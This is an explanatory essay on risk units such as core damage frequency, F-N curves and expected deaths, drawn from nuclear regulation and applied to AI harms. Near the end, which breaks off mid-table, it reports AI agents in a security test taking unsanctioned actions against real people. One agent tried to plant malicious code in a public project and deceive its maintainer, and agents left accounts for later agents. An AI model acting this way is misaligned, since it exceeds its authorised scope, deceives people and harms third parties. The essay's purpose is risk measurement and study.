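# Measuring AI risk in the units of safety-critical industries: core damage frequency, F-N curves, micromorts, the value of a statistical life and QALYs

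## What a unit of risk is and what it is for

A unit of risk is a measure people can use to express and compare different dangers and, where the unit allows it, add them. Several professions have their own. Nuclear regulators estimate how often a reactor's fuel will be seriously damaged. Planners who decide what can be built near a chemical plant plot the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths they cause. Economists put a price on small changes in the chance of dying, and health services count years of life, giving less weight to years in poor health.

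*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common limits for AI companies, treats expected harm as the "natural currency", or unit of risk, for misuse, meaning cases in which an AI system helps a person to cause damage. Such a unit is attractive because it makes risks easier to compare. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for estimating AI risk in numbers, and one benefit it claims is that people could then compare AI risks with each other and with better-studied risks in other sectors. However, current approaches to AI measurement generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

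### Likelihood and severity

Risk here means the likelihood and severity of harm, taken together. In everyday speech the word often covers only one of them. Someone who calls it risky for a horse to jump a high fence may mean that a fall would be nasty, not that one is likely. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives this example and lists three components that any estimate needs: a probability, the event it applies to, and the severity of the consequences. People most easily forget the event, but a probability such as "one in ten thousand" means nothing without it.

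Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, turned this into a formal definition. A risk analyst answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it happens? The answers form a table in which each row holds a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole table:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

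Kaplan and Garrick accept the objection that nobody can list every scenario, and they add a row for everything the analyst has not thought of. That row needs a probability too, and there is always at least one piece of evidence about it, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. For a technology with a short accident record this evidence is weak, and the extra row may account for a large part of the total.

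They also separate risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it is a large risk in a rowing boat but a small one in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. The same distinction applies to AI. Companies mostly set their limits by what a model can do, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that capabilities are only the source of risk.

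Not every standard defines risk this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, limits risk to the probability and severity of harm. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for AI, and reactor regulators and site planners use much the same one. Benefits are considered later, when someone decides how much risk to accept.

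### Frequency and probability

Frequency is the expected number of events per year, or per reactor-year, flight-hour or other unit of exposure. Chemical accidents that killed 100 people or more happened about 0.25 times per year worldwide, or once every four years, according to the Health and Safety Executive. Unlike a probability, a frequency can be greater than one, as it is for road accidents. For rare events the two are nearly equal. A frequency of one in 1,000 per year, for example, gives a 0.09995% probability of at least one event in a given year. Practitioners therefore use the words interchangeably. The glossary in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* defines expected frequency as the probability of an event within a period.

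Kaplan and Garrick define a frequency as the outcome of repeated trials, even imaginary ones, and a probability as a degree of belief. They calibrate belief with a lottery in which you draw one coupon, blindfolded, from a mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that the coupon's number will be 632 or lower. You can use the same scale for something that will happen once or never. People often say they cannot use probability because they have too little data, but Kaplan and Garrick reply that probability is the only thing they can use in that case.

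Nobody can observe a series of human extinctions, so a yearly figure for extinction from AI is a degree of belief expressed as a frequency. The Health and Safety Executive admits that some published chances of major industrial accidents are also no more than a complex set of expert judgements. But those judgements start from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and a forecaster of extinction has no comparable data.

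### Individual risk, societal risk and expected deaths

Individual risk is the chance that one particular person dies from a given source, usually stated per year. The figure depends on whom it describes. The Executive gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average risk of death of one in twenty million is meaningless because nearly everyone it covers never hang-glides.

Societal risk is the chance that one event kills at least a given number of people. (The Executive uses the term more broadly to include lost land, economic damage and political shock, but planners plot the narrow sense.) TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, explains that an individual limit protects each person from carrying an unfair share of the danger. A societal limit instead deals with the total effect of a large accident.

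To get expected deaths, multiply the number of deaths in each outcome by that outcome's probability, and sum over all outcomes:

E = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Engineers call the expected number of deaths per year the potential loss of life. If n people all face the same individual risk, the potential loss of life is n times that risk, according to *Risk Metrics*, a reference page from the Norwegian university NTNU. Where the risk varies by location, Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* multiplies the individual risk at each point by the population density there and integrates over the area.

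Suppose two invented factories each have 10,000 people living around them who share the danger equally. Factory A averages one accident a year, and each accident kills one resident. Factory B averages one accident every 1,000 years, and each accident kills 1,000 residents.

| | Factory A | Factory B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per year | 1 | 0.001 |
| Deaths per accident | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
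| Individual risk per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more | 0 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of no deaths in 30 years | practically 0 | about 97% |

The two factories have the same expected deaths and the same individual risk, so a resident who cared only about his own survival would have no reason to prefer either. They differ only in societal risk. Over thirty years, A will almost certainly kill people, around thirty of them, one at a time. B will most likely kill nobody, but if it does kill anyone, it will kill a tenth of the town in a day.

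This is why Kaplan and Garrick reject the common phrase "probability times consequence" and prefer "probability and consequence". Multiplying the two can give a rare disaster and a frequent small accident the same value. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, another chapter of the same textbook, still uses the expected value as its main definition, but concedes that the total alone does not show whether many small accidents or a few large ones produced it. Both positions are reasonable. If every death counts the same, expected deaths are the right thing to minimise, and factories A and B are equally bad. But the Health and Safety Executive observes that people take deaths in one large accident more seriously than the same number in separate accidents, partly because a large accident also disrupts a whole district and raises questions about who was responsible. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in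 *Science, Values, and Risk*, ask whether 50 deaths in separate car crashes are equivalent to 50 in one air crash, and regard this as a legitimate question of values rather than a mistake in arithmetic.

Two risks with the same expected number of deaths can also differ in how many years of life each death takes away. By the Executive's figures, a person who dies of a cancer caused by radiation typically loses about 15 years of life, and a person who dies in an accident loses about 35. If deaths are weighted by the years lost, such a cancer death counts as 15/35, or about 0.43, of an accidental death.

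### What a common measure has to do

*An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* summarises about 25 measures, and Johansen and Rausand (2014), in *Foundations and choice of risk metrics*, explain 11 criteria for judging risk metrics. For a unit that has to work across industries, four requirements matter most. People must be able to estimate it, compare unlike dangers with it, add amounts of it together, and use it to make decisions.

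Some of the most attractive measures of risk are too hard to estimate. The Health and Safety Executive would have liked to use "total detriment", which combines the human, monetary and political harm from every possible accident, weighted by probability, but it could not calculate this. It settled for a much poorer measure that it could calculate. It took a single reference accident, one that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people, and compared its likelihood with that of other disasters the country already guarded against. AI researchers face the same obstacle. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any quantitative limit.

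How risks compare depends on what the analyst divides by. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much safer when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by deaths per employee, an example that Kunreuther and Slovic take from earlier work. Both figures are correct, but a government that needs a certain amount of coal will look at deaths per ton, while a union leader will look at deaths per employee. *Defining Risk* (Fischhoff, Watson and Hope, 1984) calls the choice of a definition of risk a political act, because it expresses the values of whoever makes it. One can accept that and still want the choice stated openly. AI risk can be measured per user, per query, per model or per year, and a company with a fast-growing product could report a falling risk per query while total harm went up.

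Risks need to be added together because people and countries face many dangers at once. To compare a reactor with its benchmark for the public, the Health and Safety Executive adds the risk from normal operation to the risk from accidents. It also insists on considering reactors as a group, and estimates that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would have about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Only harms measured in the same unit can be added, so expected deaths from a dam and from a reactor can go into one total, but a damaged reactor core can't be added to a death. Pricing harms in money gives almost all of them a common unit, though *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods built around monetary damage can miss risks that arise when several dangers interact. A plain sum misses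 those risks too. The National Academies in the United States add that a single figure can dissatisfy people who want to consider particular kinds of death or injury separately.

A risk statistic becomes a tool when it is tied to a decision. If an engineer's result is above a set limit, for example, the engineer knows that the design has to change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of such limits from two other industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

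Each of the five main units suits a different question:

- Core damage frequency (CDF): how many times per reactor-year should an operator expect a reactor's fuel to overheat and suffer serious damage?
- The F-N curve: for every number N, how many accidents per year should a country or district expect that kill N people or more?
- The micromort: how many one-in-a-million chances of death does an activity or exposure bring to one person?
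- The value of a statistical life (VSL): at what rate, scaled up to one expected death, do people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying?
- The quality-adjusted life year (QALY): how many years of full health does a harm take away, or a treatment give back?

### Two cases for comparison

Applying these units to the same two AI harms shows how the units differ. Both harms are invented for the comparison and are not forecasts.

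The extinction case is a 1% chance of human extinction spread evenly over 20 years, or about 5 in 10,000 per year. In a population of 8 billion, that 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths over the whole period, or 4 million a year. In the quality-of-life case, an AI product causes no deaths, but each of its one million users loses 2% of their quality of life for six months.

| | Extinction case | Quality-of-life case |
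|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1% over 20 years | certain, as stated |
| Severity | 8 billion deaths | 2% of quality of life for six months, for each of 1 million people |
| Individual risk of death per year | about 5 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Societal risk per year | about 5 in 10,000, for any number of deaths up to 8 billion | 0 |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 0 |

The figure of 80 million deaths in the extinction case is an average of two outcomes, a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 8 billion. This is the same pattern as factory B, on the largest possible scale. The figure also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. For one person, the danger looks more ordinary. A yearly risk of 5 in 10,000 is five times the most that the Health and Safety Executive would tolerate for a member of the public from any one large industrial plant, and half the 1 in 1,000 limit it set for workers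 in dangerous trades.

The quality-of-life case is hardly a risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, because they require uncertainty as well as damage, and here the damage is certain. An analyst who thought the damage only 10% likely would multiply the loss by 0.1. The zeros in the table would remain, because three of its measures count only deaths. Industrial regulators know about this gap. The Health and Safety Executive warns that its own tables compare only the chances of death, and cites the 1976 accident at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy. The plant released dioxins, which are not known to have killed anyone but may have harmed the health of a large number of people.

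## Limiting how often a reactor core may be damaged

Core damage frequency (CDF) is how often a reactor's fuel is expected to be seriously damaged, whether or not any radiation escapes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, works with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Engineers can't measure such a low frequency by waiting for accidents at one plant, so they calculate it by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks a rare accident into a chain of more common failures.

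### Calculating a core damage frequency

A PRA begins with an initiating event, which is anything that upsets normal operation. Suppose an invented reactor loses power from the grid 0.05 times per year, or once every 20 years. The reactor shuts down at once, but radioactive decay goes on heating the fuel, and pumps have to keep water flowing over it. The engineers draw an event tree, a diagram that branches each time a safety system either works or fails. Three questions decide the outcome here:

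1. Do the emergency diesel generators start? If they do, electric pumps cool the core.
2. If they do not, does a backup pump driven by the reactor's own steam cool the core? It fails 1 time in 10.
3. If the steam pump works, does grid power return before the batteries that control the pump run down? 1 time in 10, it does not.

The probability for the diesel generators comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure of a system to its possible causes. The plant has two generators and needs only one. Each fails on its own 2 times in 100, so both fail independently with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. A shared cause, such as a flood or a batch of bad fuel, disables both with a probability of 0.0006. Either route leaves the plant without diesel power, so the engineers add them:

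P(no diesel power) ≈ 0.0004 + 0.0006 = 0.001

Over a million reactor-years the grid fails 50,000 times, and in 50 of those cases the diesels fail too.

| Path through the event tree | Times per million reactor-years | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Diesels work | 49,950 | safe |
| Diesels fail, steam pump works, grid returns in time | 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5 | safe |
| Diesels fail, steam pump works, grid returns too late | 50 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 4.5 | damaged |
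| Diesels fail, steam pump fails | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | damaged |

Loss of grid power therefore damages the core 9.5 times per million reactor-years. The engineers repeat the exercise for burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and every other initiating event they can think of. They multiply the frequency f of each one by the probability c that it ends in core damage, and add the results:

CDF = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

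If all the other events contribute 30 per million, the CDF is 39.5 per million reactor-years, or about 1 in 25,000. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is 100 per million, so this reactor passes.

### How the number gained acceptance

In the early years of commercial nuclear power, regulators did not think they needed such a figure. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, relied on barriers: metal cladding around the fuel, a steel vessel around the core and a containment building around everything. It assumed that the containment would hold even in the worst accident it considered credible, and therefore that a large release could not happen. WASH-740, the AEC's 1957 study, had calculated that a large release could kill up to 3,400 people, but it gave no reliable probability of one happening.

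That position became untenable in 1966. Utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and the AEC's expert advisers realised that a molten core of that size might burn through the vessel and then breach the containment. The barriers were not independent, because one meltdown could defeat all of them. The AEC turned to emergency cooling systems to prevent meltdowns. These systems relied on pumps and valves, which sometimes fail, so it became important to know how often.

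The first full estimate of how often a reactor core would melt came from WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology prepared for the NRC. WASH-1400 used event trees and fault trees to analyse two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. That was more often than many engineers had assumed, but the study also found that most meltdowns would kill few people or none.

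*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of attempts to reform the NRC, describes the reaction to the study. Critics particularly attacked the executive summary, which presented reactor accidents as less likely and less serious than fires, air crashes, toxic releases and natural disasters. The NRC appointed a review group, which judged the method sound but the stated uncertainty far too small. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its approval of the summary and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable, but it kept the method.

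Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks, made worse by operator error, as a leading route to a meltdown. According to Longstreth and colleagues, later analysts credited the study with pointing to the right type of accident and predicting that the health effects would be slight.

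President Carter's commission on the accident criticised the NRC, and its recommendations led the agency to state the level of safety it was aiming for. The NRC published its safety goals in 1986 and in 1995 issued a policy statement encouraging the use of PRA.

### From a limit on deaths to a limit on core damage

The 1986 goals start from individual risk. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) quotes the two numerical targets, which the NRC calls quantitative health objectives. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population of the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The NRC chose 0.1% so that living near a reactor would bring no significant additional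 risk, but added that a plant exceeding this figure would not necessarily create a significant additional risk.

An American's yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the accident objective allows 5 in 10 million. The yearly risk of fatal cancer was about 2 in 1,000, so the cancer objective allows 2 in a million.

To turn these into limits on a reactor, the NRC's staff needed the probability that a neighbour dies if an accident happens. They took it from a detailed study of the Surry plant in Virginia, one of the two that WASH-1400 had analysed. The worst results there were a 3% chance of prompt death for a person within a mile of a large early release, and a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer for a person within ten miles of a damaged core whose containment had failed. "Early" means that the radiation escapes before the people nearby can evacuate. The staff then tried out round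 figures for the two frequencies:

| Event | Proposed limit per reactor-year | Chance that it kills a given neighbour | Resulting yearly risk | Allowed yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 3 in 10 million | 5 in 10 million |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 4 in 10 million | 20 in 10 million |

Both limits satisfy the health objectives. The core damage limit is about five times stricter than it has to be, even assuming the containment fails every time.

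The staff hold new designs to stricter figures for releases. White lists a limit of 1 in a million per year for any large release, early or late, and a requirement that the containment fail in fewer than one in ten core-damage accidents. A plant exactly at the core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, with a containment that failed in one in ten of those accidents, would have a large release once in 100,000 years, which is ten times the release limit. A new design therefore needs a much lower core damage frequency or a much more reliable containment.

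Core damage frequency doesn't apply to the two AI harms in this comparison, because neither involves a reactor. The health objective behind the limit can still be applied to them by analogy. The extinction case gives each person a yearly risk of death of 5 in 10,000, which happens to equal the American background risk from accidents. The objective allows only 0.1% of that background risk, so the extinction case is a thousand times over the limit. The quality-of-life case meets the objective because it causes no deaths.

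### Why regulators do not simply limit deaths

A limit on deaths seems more direct than a limit on damaged fuel, but it requires a calculation that continues well beyond the reactor. Engineers must estimate how much radioactive material escapes, which way the wind carries it, how many people live there, how quickly they leave and how many cancers a given dose causes. White considers measuring deaths directly close to infeasible and doubts that the extra analysis would help the regulator much. Each added step also adds uncertainty, and the operator controls few of them, since a plant manager can install another pump but can't decide where people build houses.

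Another advantage of counting damaged cores is that it includes serious accidents that a count of deaths would miss, such as Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time. Regulators can also study near misses, in which several safety systems failed and one more failure would have damaged the core.

CDF is convenient, but it gives the same weight to a meltdown inside an intact containment as to one that contaminates a province. The NRC therefore also uses large early release frequency. The link from core damage to deaths is only as reliable as the percentages from Surry.

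White notes that the NRC has consistently used the health objectives and the figures derived from them to inform its decisions, but has not made them requirements. The NRC does not automatically close a plant whose CDF rises above 1 in 10,000. To license a plant, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which operators of conventional reactors mostly provide by following detailed rules on design, construction and operation.

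### Judging a change to a plant

The figures matter most when an operator wants to change something in its licence. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, sets out how the staff judge the resulting increase in risk:

| Increase in CDF, per million reactor-years | Increase in large early releases, per million reactor-years | How the NRC's staff treat the request |
|---|---|---|
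| less than 1 | less than 0.1 | very small: they will consider it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | small: they will consider it if the total is under 100 for core damage and 10 for large early releases |
| more than 10 | more than 1 | they will not normally consider it |

Suppose the operator of the invented reactor wants to take one diesel generator out of service for longer repairs, which raises that generator's average probability of failure from 0.02 to 0.05. The probability of having no diesel power rises to 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.0006 = 0.0016. The frequency of core damage from grid failures rises from 9.5 to 15.2 per million, an increase of 5.7. The total rises to 45.2 per million, so the staff would consider the request.

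They would not approve it on the number alone. Under the guide, they would also consider whether the plant would still comply with the regulations, keep adequate safety margins and maintain defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that no single failure can cause a disaster. The operator has to monitor the effects afterwards. All of this is guidance, and an operator may propose another way to show that a change is safe.

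### Comparing the estimates with the record

Five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That is one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 if the three Fukushima meltdowns are counted as one because a single tsunami caused them. Both rates are higher than the NRC's limit of 1 in 10,000 and much higher than the 1 in 20,000 estimated in WASH-1400.

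The estimated frequency of core damage depends on which accidents are counted. Longstreth and colleagues recount that two fuel assemblies melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, an experimental type of reactor near Detroit, without any release of radiation. Several other early reactors had partial meltdowns, and an analyst who includes them all gets a considerably higher frequency.

Three accidents are also too few to establish whether the early estimate was right. If accidents occur at random, three in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible with a true frequency between about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 2,300, at 95% confidence. Even if the true frequency were 1 in 20,000, there would be an 8% chance of three or more accidents over that period. WASH-1400 also analysed only two American designs, while Chernobyl was a very different Soviet reactor with no comparable containment. The record suggests that the estimate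 was too optimistic for the world's reactors as a whole, but it doesn't prove that it was wrong for the plants it covered.

Even an accurate estimate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would be less reassuring for the world than for one town. If 400 reactors all just met the limit, the world should expect a damaged core every 25 years. Some developers of the newest designs claim core damage frequencies below 1 in a million, which the operating record cannot confirm because 400 such reactors would need 2,500 years to accumulate a million reactor-years.

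### Shared causes, missing scenarios and human error

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. In the invented plant, an analyst who overlooked the shared cause would put core damage from grid failures at 3.8 per million instead of 9.5. In real accidents, several failures have often shared a cause. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama who was using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cable insulation, and the fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded nearly all of the backup generators. Analysts account for shared causes by estimating from operating data what share of failures affect several machines together, and by adding those failures to the fault tree, as in the example. This works for causes that have left data, but not for a flood higher than any on record.

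Missing scenarios are harder to deal with, because an omission always makes the total too low. PRAs now cover fires, floods and earthquakes in much more detail than in 1975, but no list is complete, as Kaplan and Garrick accepted when they added a row for whatever the analyst had not thought of. Defenders of PRA answer that the results are most trustworthy as comparisons. If the analyses of two versions of a plant omit the same scenario, the error largely cancels out of the difference between them, even though both totals are too low. That supports the way Regulatory Guide 1.174 judges changes. It gives less support to quoting a CDF as the actual chance of a meltdown, and the argument fails if the change itself affects the part of the plant that the analyst has missed.

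Human error falls between these two problems. Analysts use simulator exercises and past events to estimate the probability that an operator will forget to open a valve. It is much harder to predict when an operator will misunderstand what is happening and deliberately do the wrong thing, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they reduced the cooling. People can also rescue a plant in ways that no event tree includes, so the estimate can be too high as well as too low.

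Longstreth and colleagues report that the General Accounting Office, the American government's auditor, welcomed the NRC's use of PRA but warned against making it the "sole or primary basis for regulatory decisions", because there was so little data on the risks. The requirements for margins and defence in depth still provide much of their protection when the PRA's estimate is wrong.

### Reactors without a comparable core

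The NRC's limits are based on a large light-water reactor, the common type that uses ordinary water to cool solid fuel. The percentages from Surry are for a reactor that produces 2,441 megawatts of heat. White compares this with a 5-megawatt microreactor, which would contain several hundred times less radioactive material at the same stage of operation. Damage to the microreactor's core could do far less harm, yet the two events would count the same under a limit of 1 in 10,000.

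In some reactor designs, core damage is hard to identify. One type of fuel seals uranium inside tiny coated particles, each of which acts as its own containment, so damage may depend on how many particles leak. In some molten-salt reactors, the fuel is liquid during normal operation, so a meltdown in the usual sense cannot occur.

Between 2020 and 2023 the NRC's staff tried to solve this by returning to the risk of death as the measure. They drafted new rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, that would for the first time have required applicants to show that they met the health objectives. This requirement would have suited any type of reactor, but would have forced every applicant to produce a detailed PRA. The commissioners rejected this requirement in March 2024. One of them, Annie Caputo, wanted the objectives to remain only a gauge of safety. The chairman, Christopher Hanson,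 thought a single mandatory measure would be needlessly inflexible.

The version the NRC published for comment in October 2024 instead asked each applicant to propose a "comprehensive risk metric", which could be CDF, a release frequency, the health objectives or something new. White, whose organisation promotes advanced reactors, supports the approach but notes that the draft said little about what the NRC would accept. More fundamentally, if every developer chooses its own measure, people can no longer compare one reactor with another, which is a large part of the purpose of a common unit. The final Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC (2026).

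An alternative is to limit how often an accident may occur according to the radiation dose it would cause, with lower limits for higher doses. Under an industry method that the NRC has endorsed, the developer calculates how often each accident sequence would occur and what dose it would give at the site boundary. This works for any reactor because the limits don't depend on damage to a core.

### The proposals of July 2026

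On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed two large packages of changes, one on reactor licensing and one on radiation protection. It was responding to a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to revise its regulations wholesale.

The licensing package would give CDF a more direct role. American operators may make minor changes to a plant without asking the NRC first if the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment failure. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let them use a PRA to show this. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's panel of outside experts, gives the thresholds. A change would have to add less than 0.5 per million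 reactor-years to the CDF and less than 0.05 per million to the frequency of large early releases. The plant's total CDF would also have to stay below the familiar 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and its total frequency of large early releases below 1 in 100,000.

These increments are half of what Regulatory Guide 1.174 counts as very small, which is reasonable for changes the NRC will not have approved in advance. The longer diesel repairs in the example, at 5.7 per million, would still need approval. However, the invented reactor could make about 120 changes of just under 0.5 per million each before it reached the ceiling on its total CDF, which by then would have more than doubled.

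The same package would sort initiating events by frequency. Operators would use traditional cautious methods to analyse events that happen at least once in 10,000 reactor-years, and more realistic assumptions for events between that and once in a million. They would not normally have to analyse rarer ones. To allow for uncertainty, they would use the upper end of each event's estimated frequency range. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found the approach workable but suggested limits on consequences as well, since risk depends on both frequency and consequences. Screening events one at a time can also hide their combined frequency. A hundred events at 0.9 per million reactor-years each would together occur 90 times per million reactor-years, although most of them would not damage the core.

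The NRC would also allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of risks and benefits to society justified it. CDF does not help with that decision, because moving a reactor closer to a city puts more people in danger without changing how often its core is likely to be damaged.

The radiation package concerns routine exposure more than accidents, but it raises the question of whether a danger must still be reduced once it is below a limit. Under the present rules, American nuclear plants, hospitals and universities must obey fixed dose limits and also keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. It is the radiation version of ALARP, the rule that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable even when it is under the limit.

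The NRC proposes to delete ALARA and keep the dose limits. It argues that the principle is subjective, that inspectors may enforce it inconsistently, and that it rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which any additional dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. The agency thinks this model may lead to excessive caution at low doses. A graded system would replace ALARA. According to FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year would need training, and those who might receive more than 0.5 rem would need individual monitoring. The annual limit would stay at 5 rem.

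Most of the disagreement is about whether doses under the limit do any harm. If risk is proportional to dose, a worker who receives 4 rem a year bears eight times the added risk of one who receives 0.5, but a fixed limit does not distinguish between them. In the Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, McDermott (2026) raises the possibility that doses could gradually rise towards the limits. The NRC answers that the limits are already well below the levels associated with health effects.

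The NRC's own proposal still relies partly on the linear model. According to FYI, an employer could decline to add protection by showing that it costs too much, and the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold. A single price per person-rem makes sense only if every rem adds the same risk, as the linear model assumes. The expected savings are modest, at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry by the NRC's estimate.

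Neither package appears to have become final by mid-November 2026. The public had until 31 August to comment on both. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, gives December 2026 as the estimated date for the final licensing rule. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing expects that the radiation changes could take effect in early 2027.

The NRC has completed other rules under the same executive order. In October it finalized a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactor projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. In November it issued a rule that limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and reviews required by statute, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews,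 Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). That rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. If the NRC also adopts the July proposals, operators will rely more on their own PRAs, and the outside experts who advise the NRC will review fewer of its decisions.

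## Finding an equivalent of core damage for AI

Core damage is useful to regulators because it lies between an ordinary fault and a disaster, and because the Surry study links it to deaths. An AI equivalent would need to be a recognisable event short of disaster, with a unit of exposure like the reactor-year and a known probability of leading to harm.

None of the obvious units of exposure is as good as the reactor-year. A model-year, meaning one AI model in service for one year, might cover a thousand users or a hundred million. Counting the hours worked by agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, adjusts for the amount of use, but a faster agent does more in an hour and has more chances to do damage. A regulator who approves each release might prefer to count per deployment, but a small trial and a worldwide launch would count the same. White's comparison of a microreactor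 with a full-sized plant raises the same difficulty.

### Candidate events

An agent may act outside the scope its operator authorised, for example by interfering with a computer system unrelated to its task. Investigators can often establish this from the agent's logs. However, such acts range from opening the wrong file to a sustained attack on a stranger, so a regulator would have to set a minimum severity, just as the definition of core damage excludes minor damage to the fuel.

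Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, resembles core damage in another way. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans, so one event defeats several barriers at once, as a molten core could. The model-year is a natural unit here, because the weights are exposed for as long as a company stores them. But the harm depends on who the thief is and what other models are available. The theft adds little danger if a freely downloadable model can do the same things but may add a great deal if no other model can, so a single percentage like the 0.4% from Surry could not cover both cases.

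A model could also give an attacker decisive help, without which the attack would have failed. To recognise this, an investigator has to work out what the attacker would have managed alone. The link between such help and harm also differs between types of attack. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 study by the research organisation GovAI, considers an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. The attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The study finds no single technical bottleneck that AI could remove, so an attacker might get excellent technical help and still be far from causing such a blackout.

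The link is clearer for worms, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, also from July 2026, John Halstead and Luca Righetti tie the harm to one skill, writing elite exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws in software). If AI gave that skill to a quarter of moderately skilled attackers, worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. The skill is a useful warning sign, but it has no frequency, as core damage does, because a model either has a capability or lacks it.

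### A count of near misses

Unauthorised action is the candidate with a usable public count. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of those runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

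Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 14.6%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the runs were independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity.

The average also combines very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
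|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
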